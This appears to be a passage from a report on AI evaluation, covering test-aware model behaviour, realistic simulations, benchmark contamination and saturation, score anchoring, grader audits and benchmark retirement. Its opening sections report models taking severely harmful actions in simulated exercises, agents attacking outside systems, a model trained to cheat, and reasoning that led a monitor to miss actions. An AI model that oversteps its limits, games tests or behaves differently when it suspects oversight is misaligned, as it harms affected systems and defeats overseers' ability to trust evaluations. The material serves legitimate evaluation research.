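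Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic then simulated that situation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

By contrast, in its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet and found six runs with such attacks, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have missed all six about 96% of the time. The two rates come from different mixes of models and tasks, but they show how a model can fail most of the time in one situation and still look safe in a large general test.

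The 82% doesn't predict behaviour in real use either, because Anthropic's automated tester tried to provoke misbehaviour and nobody knows how often real tasks create the same conditions. In every harmful run, the model's output also correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. A tester can't easily tell whether such a model would stop if the situation were real or continue with another excuse.

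A model that behaves worse when it suspects a test is also dangerous in real use, because it may mistake real situations for tests. When asked whether conversations were tests, GPT-5.2 classed 5.4% of real ones as tests. At that rate, if one conversation in 1,000 were a test and the model recognised every test, about 98% of the conversations it classed as tests would be real.

Another simulation shows why testers should check that a test can detect the fault they are looking for. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and none of its released models attacked. That result alone could have meant that the test was too easy to pass, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, so the test could at least identify a model with a strong tendency to misbehave.

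Anthropic also described a release decision that was affected by an imprecise safety test. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting limits. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, and now considers the release a mistake. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

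### Can more realistic tests solve the problem?

Supporters of realistic tests can point to OpenAI's simulated conversations, which GPT-5.2 classed as tests about as rarely as real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because they use files and outside services. To simulate them, Williams and colleagues had a language model generate the responses of the agent's tools. Another model, asked to pick the real run from a pair, chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original run, the project's code, past tool responses and read-only network services. UK AISI has also built a tool that imitates realistic deployment for its alignment tests.

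Sceptics argue partly that models may become able to tell tests from deployment. OpenAI's judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might still spot the difference. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was, so adding convincing detail to an odd request may not help. Anthropic expects that models' actions may eventually become too sophisticated for tests to simulate realistically.

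Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internals because evaluation awareness increasingly affects purely behavioural tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning readable, giving outside evaluators meaningful access and strengthening safeguards after release. But readable reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the monitor was not given the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

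More realistic tests seem likely to solve much of the problem for common behaviour in ordinary conversations, where testers have plenty of real examples to copy. They can't do the same for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there are no examples to copy and no responsible tester would let a model cause real damage to find out whether it would.

Testing risky situations more often than they occur in deployment can help measure rare harms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is of a risky kind, and a model passes 10,000 realistic tests of that kind without a failure. The upper limit on its failure rate in risky conversations is then 0.03%, so they would add at most about three failures per 10 million conversations overall. An ordinary random sample would need about 10 million conversations to include as many risky ones. The calculation doesn't cover the other 999 conversations in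 1,000, which may include risks that testers haven't thought of. Before the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic's testers had not thought to include an impossible exercise with a real internet connection among the risky situations.

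## What keeps a benchmark informative for longer?

Each kind of benchmark failure needs its own remedy. Hiding the test items stops developers from training on them, but it doesn't fix a grader that rejects correct answers, and a better grader is little help once every leading model scores 98%. Most remedies also have drawbacks, usually that they take money or expert time, or make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

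### Private test sets

The most direct protection against contamination is to keep the test items secret, run each model on them and publish only the scores. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme launched in 2026, does this with models that developers volunteer. Its first test data come from quantum dots, genomics and video.

A model can't have memorised test items that never left the organiser's computers. But secrecy doesn't prevent benchmark-targeted training, because a developer who knows what kind of problem the hidden test contains can generate similar ones. Secrecy also doesn't give scores more room to improve, and the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues includes too few private benchmarks to show whether it delays saturation.

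The main drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders can't check it. Auditors found SWE-bench's faulty graders because they could read them, and equally bad graders in a private benchmark might go unnoticed for years. An organiser can reduce this risk by publishing a sample of items and letting independent auditors read the rest. Keeping the questions secret is also difficult because many models run only on their developers' servers, so the organiser has to send the questions to the company it is testing and trust it not to keep them.

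### New and altered questions

Another defence against leaks is to use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that models did far worse on Codeforces programming problems published after their training data ended. On older problems, success was closely related to how often a problem appeared on GitHub. The GitHub finding is weaker evidence of memorisation, because popular problems may also be easier.

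LiveBench began with questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, along with harder versions of older tasks. Each update replaces about a sixth of its roughly 1,000 questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole benchmark should be replaced in about six months. The new questions stay private for a month.

The benchmark has kept growing. According to *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), it had 21 datasets in seven categories by May 2026. However, the updates have not kept the top models' scores from converging. In late 2024, the best model scored 64.7% and led by six points. By the time of Akhtar and colleagues' study, the top five were only about a point apart.

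LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming competitions and records when each one appeared, so testers can limit a model's score to problems newer than its training data. This works only as long as someone keeps adding problems. As of 10 July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, the latest release had 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. A model with more recent training data may have trained on any of them. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5% and two other models within about a point. Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

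*AntiLeakBench* (2024) criticises both benchmarks for needing a lot of human labour and for relying on newly released material, which may repeat older content. Its own questions use real-world facts that have recently changed, but these will stay new only until developers next update their training data.

Altering known items takes less work than finding new ones. White and colleagues reworded competition problems and shuffled the answer options. They also used a program to generate logic puzzles, such as working out which person in a line likes garlic. These methods prevent a model from relying on memorised answers. But training on some MuSR puzzles made Olmo 3 better at others of the same type, so generating endless similar puzzles does little to protect against training aimed at the benchmark.

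### Comparing scores from different editions

New questions make leaks less likely but make old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose a model scores 95% on the sixth of the questions that LiveBench is about to replace and 75% on the rest, for a total of 78%. If it scores 50% on the replacements, its total falls to 71%, although the model hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page notes that each release has a fixed set of tasks, which allows fair comparisons within that release.

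The simplest solution is to run the old models again. White and colleagues planned to keep at most 50 models on the leaderboard and test them on about 200 new questions a month, which is up to about 10,000 answers. Rerunning models is affordable for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours, and it is impossible if a company has withdrawn the old model. A smaller problem, according to the *LiveBench* page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of testing software, is that an update can break the code if it adds a task that needs a new scoring method.

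If rerunning the old models isn't practical, the organiser can put some of the same items in both editions. These shared items, called anchors, show how much of a change in score comes from the models and how much from the questions. For example, each edition might have 400 items of its own and the same 100 anchors.

| Model | Edition | Score on the edition's own items | Score on the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
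| A | January | 80% | 70% |
| B | July | 76% | 80% |

B looks worse on the editions' own items but did better on the anchors. To put the two editions on one scale, compare the odds of a correct answer on the anchors:

odds ratio = (0.80 / 0.20) / (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 1.71

If B's odds are also 1.71 times A's on the other items, B's odds on the January items would be 4 × 1.71 ≈ 6.9, which corresponds to a score of about 87%. A's odds on the July items would be 3.17 / 1.71 ≈ 1.85, a score of about 65%. The July edition is therefore harder, and B is probably the better model.

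This is a simplified version of the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty. With only 100 anchors, the 95% interval for B's score on the January items runs from about 78% to 93%, if the two models' errors on the anchors are independent. With 400 anchors, it would run from about 83% to 90%.

The choice of anchors also matters. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares versions of a benchmark in different languages and uses as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least across the versions. Researchers can then find items that became harder in translation without assuming that the models are equally able in every language.

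Anchors must also suit the models being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses anchors to define a scale to which new items can be added later, and keeps only those that at least one model in a reference group passes between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is much stronger than that group, there may be too few anchors near its level to measure it, so the method generates harder ones.

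Leaks are a more serious problem, because anchors have to stay in use longer than other items. If B had memorised some of the anchors, the calculation would overstate both its ability and the difficulty of the July edition. Anchors should therefore stay private, and the organiser should check whether new models improve faster on them than on other items of similar difficulty.

Even if two benchmarks share no items, they can be placed on a common scale when some models have been evaluated on both, as described earlier. Lin and Lin note that a saturated benchmark on such a scale can still separate weaker models that score near zero on a harder one.

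### What Epoch AI would give up

Harder tasks address saturation directly. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks written with more than 300 experts in 55 fields. In June 2026, leading agents fully passed an average of less than 1% of the tasks in its hardest tier. A tier that hard leaves plenty of room for progress, but buyers can learn almost nothing from it about which of today's agents is better.

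Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the usual design for reasoning benchmarks no longer works. Traditionally, such a benchmark used only text, had easily graded answers, and consisted of problems that human experts could solve within hours but AI could not. Epoch AI advises giving up at least one of these features.

| Feature given up | Epoch AI's example | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Matching photographed furniture parts to steps in IKEA instructions | Models are improving quickly here too |
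| Short tasks | A series of card games, or writing a good C compiler | Each attempt takes longer, so tests have fewer items |
| Easy grading | Official judges marking AI solutions at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts' time, and disagreements between them |
| Experts do better than AI | Unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can check | Nobody knows how hard an item is |

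Some benchmarks cost much more than others. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make an interesting test with images in a week. The best models scored around 40% on its furniture test, which came out of a staff outing. Long tasks are much more expensive, and a benchmark with only a few of them gives an imprecise score. For example, a score of 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

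Giving up one feature of a benchmark may not keep it informative for much longer. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one test of reasoning over very long texts, where earlier models had scored below 40%. Tasks without a maximum score should last longer. For example, a benchmark that measures how much a model speeds up a program can still distinguish between models after they pass the best human result. By contrast, each unsolved mathematics problem can test only once whether a model can solve something new.

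Epoch AI also defends keeping some narrow reasoning tests alongside realistic projects. If an agent fails a long project, the result alone doesn't show whether it reasoned badly, misread a file or ran out of time.

### Auditing the grader

Making tasks harder doesn't fix broken graders, which were a main reason OpenAI gave up two coding benchmarks. Graders written for each task, like those of DeepSWE, can avoid the narrow tests that came with SWE-bench's borrowed code, but someone independent still has to check them. NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation favours what a machine can score easily, which may not be what the evaluator wants to measure.

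A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty about how many items are faulty. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen items and find no faults, as many as 5% of all items could be faulty, by the 3/n rule used for safety tests. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to check about 300 items and find no faults. With three reviewers per item, as in SWE-bench Verified, that is about 900 reviews.

Even a careful review before release will miss faults that appear only when a capable agent attempts the task. Testers therefore need to keep reading records of agents' attempts, including the successful ones, because nobody has a reason to complain about an unfair pass.

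### CORE-Bench after saturation

CORE-Bench Hard has 45 tasks in which an agent gets the code and data behind a research paper and must reproduce its results. Claude Opus 4.5 did so well with a new harness based on Claude Code, after some corrections to the grading, that the maintainers declared the benchmark solved on their *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then asked what else the benchmark could show.

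The team first read the records of the best agents' attempts, with help from a language model. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Some shortcuts let an agent read the answer from an existing file without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The team removed or repaired the faulty tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39-task version, the best agent still scored 100% and several others scored 97.4%.

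To test whether this success would transfer, they wrote 19 tasks, mainly from physics, engineering and economics, which have different software and habits. Twelve agents scored between 84% and 100%. This is encouraging but imprecise, since even a perfect score on 19 tasks has a 95% interval that extends down to 83%. The team also removed five of the tasks after investigating agents' failures. Removing them was right if they were faulty, but a search that starts from failures is less likely to find tasks that agents passed unfairly.

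The harness made a large difference. GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 94.9% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's original harness. Claude Opus 4.6, however, did better in CORE-Agent (100%) than in a third harness, OpenCode (82.1%). A buyer therefore can't assume that the best model from one leaderboard and the best harness from another will give the best result together.

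Two equal scores could also hide different failures. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in CORE-Agent and seven in OpenCode, but it failed only one task in both. Some of this difference is probably luck, because a second run in the same harness would also fail somewhat different tasks.

Measuring cost distinguished agents that had the same accuracy. GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% accuracy of GPT-5.4 at high effort and cost about 60% less. Nadgir and colleagues also ran five agents five more times each and asked how confident they were in their answers. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence was lower in runs with more software errors, and it identified wrong answers no better than guessing, so a user could not rely on it to decide which results to check.

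The last part of the study measured how much an AI agent helped people. Five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true difference may be larger, because five of the unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did nearly everything itself.

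The five participants co-authored the study and knew when they were using AI, which could have affected how hard they worked. No one independently checked that the reproductions were correct, so a fast but wrong one would count as a success. The experiment is good evidence that this agent saves time on such work, but it doesn't show that a higher CORE-Bench score means a greater saving, because it tested only one agent.

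Nadgir and colleagues use these results to criticise the habit of replacing a benchmark as soon as accuracy saturates. The criticism is fair for people who want to use an agent, since they need to know its cost and reliability, but a company testing whether its next model is more capable still needs harder tasks. Most of these measurements would also have been useful before saturation, as the researchers point out.

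An older benchmark can remain informative if it records more than success. WorkBench tests agents on office tasks such as sending email. In March 2024, the best agent completed 43% of the tasks. On 26% of them it did some harm that the user hadn't asked for, for example by sending an email to someone it wasn't meant for. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 89% and caused harm on 2.5%. The harm rate still matters to an employer even when the success rate has little room left to rise. However, because the benchmark is old, leaked items may account for part of the improvement.

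### When to withdraw a benchmark

Benchmarks often stay in use out of habit. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, add that developers have little reason to drop a test that makes their models look good, and that a benchmark's makers may want to protect their earlier work. They propose seven grounds for withdrawal:

- saturation
- contamination
- unbalanced data that rewards a trivial strategy
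- too many wrong answers in the key
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- words or labels whose meaning has changed

Some faults can be fixed without withdrawing the whole benchmark. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a finding that 57% of the virology questions checked in MMLU had errors, compared with about 6.5% for the benchmark as a whole. MMLU's maintainers could remove or correct the virology questions, keep the rest and release the revised benchmark under a new version number. Corrections won't help if the task itself has become irrelevant.

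When a benchmark is withdrawn, their framework requires a public report that gives the reasons, the affected version, a timetable, any replacement and instructions for interpreting old scores. Researchers could still access the withdrawn test, and its makers could appeal. The notice should appear wherever people originally found the benchmark.

The framework deliberately sets no numerical thresholds, which leaves room for argument about when to act. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers write revision and retirement criteria before release. For example, a benchmark meant to rank leading models might be retired from that use if paired comparisons can't separate the first model from the fifth in two successive quarters. Another rule could remove any item whose grader two independent reviewers consider faulty. Setting rules in advance makes it harder for a company to abandon a benchmark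 just when a rival takes the lead.

A good rule for retiring a benchmark should also specify which use is ending. A test that can no longer rank the best models may still detect regressions or distinguish between cheaper models. Whoever recommends a replacement should audit it first, as OpenAI's short-lived endorsement of SWE-Bench Pro showed.

San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep lists of withdrawn benchmarks for dangerous abilities, and that companies selling models in the EU update their published results accordingly. An official list would reach companies that ignore academic criticism, but the process might be slow. GPQA separated the best models for little more than two years, and a long review and appeal could take up much of that time.

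### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST divides its practices into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. They are voluntary. NAAIMES built on that draft in July with advice for outside evaluators. Before using a benchmark, they should:

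- write down what it claims to measure and how that relates to their purpose
- read some of the items
- check for saturation, contamination and a suitable range of difficulty
- work out whether it has enough items to detect the differences they care about

These checks would have caught several of the problems described in earlier sections, but the NAAIMES guide leaves out some of the hardest cases. It doesn't cover interpreting results or building new tests, and it excludes tests of agents, of models' tendencies and of how much a model helps people, although it refers to other work on some of these.

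Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on agents' reliability. In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one test for everyone, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The EU's guidance has more force. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer therefore has to show that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, that the result holds outside the test, and that someone else could repeat it. The first two requirements would be hard to meet with a saturated or leaked benchmark. External validity is especially hard to show, since the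 studies of usefulness and safety described earlier found that results often don't hold outside the test.

### New test items from real failures

Deployed systems fail in ways that no test designer thought of, and developers can turn these failures into new test items. If an agent deletes another team's file while clearing a shared folder, the developer can recreate the folder with invented data and write a grader that checks whether the agent frees enough space without deleting anything still in use. The developer can check the recreation by running the faulty agent on it. If that agent always passes, the recreation is missing something important. The developer should also add a version in which deleting the file is correct, or an agent could pass by never deleting anything.

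One item is not enough to show that a fault is gone, since developers may train the model until it handles that exact folder. Several variants, some private, give better evidence. Items from real failures are also a biased sample of what can go wrong, because they include only failures that somebody noticed.

In NIST's report on monitoring AI after release, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe growing demand for such monitoring but few established practices or validated methods, and no settled terminology.

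Monitoring is also slow to find rare faults. Suppose a model gives a million replies a day and one in 100,000 contains a certain dangerous error. Reviewers who read 1,000 random replies a day will find their first case after about 100 days on average, by which time users will have received about 1,000 replies containing the error. Automatic filters and user complaints can shorten the delay, but both may miss a new fault.

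Waiting for a real case before writing a test may be acceptable for an invented citation, which the developer can correct later. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, even one success could be a disaster. Developers have to write tests for such harms before the first case, using blocked attempts, near misses and scenarios from experts, so they have no real cases to show whether the tests are realistic.
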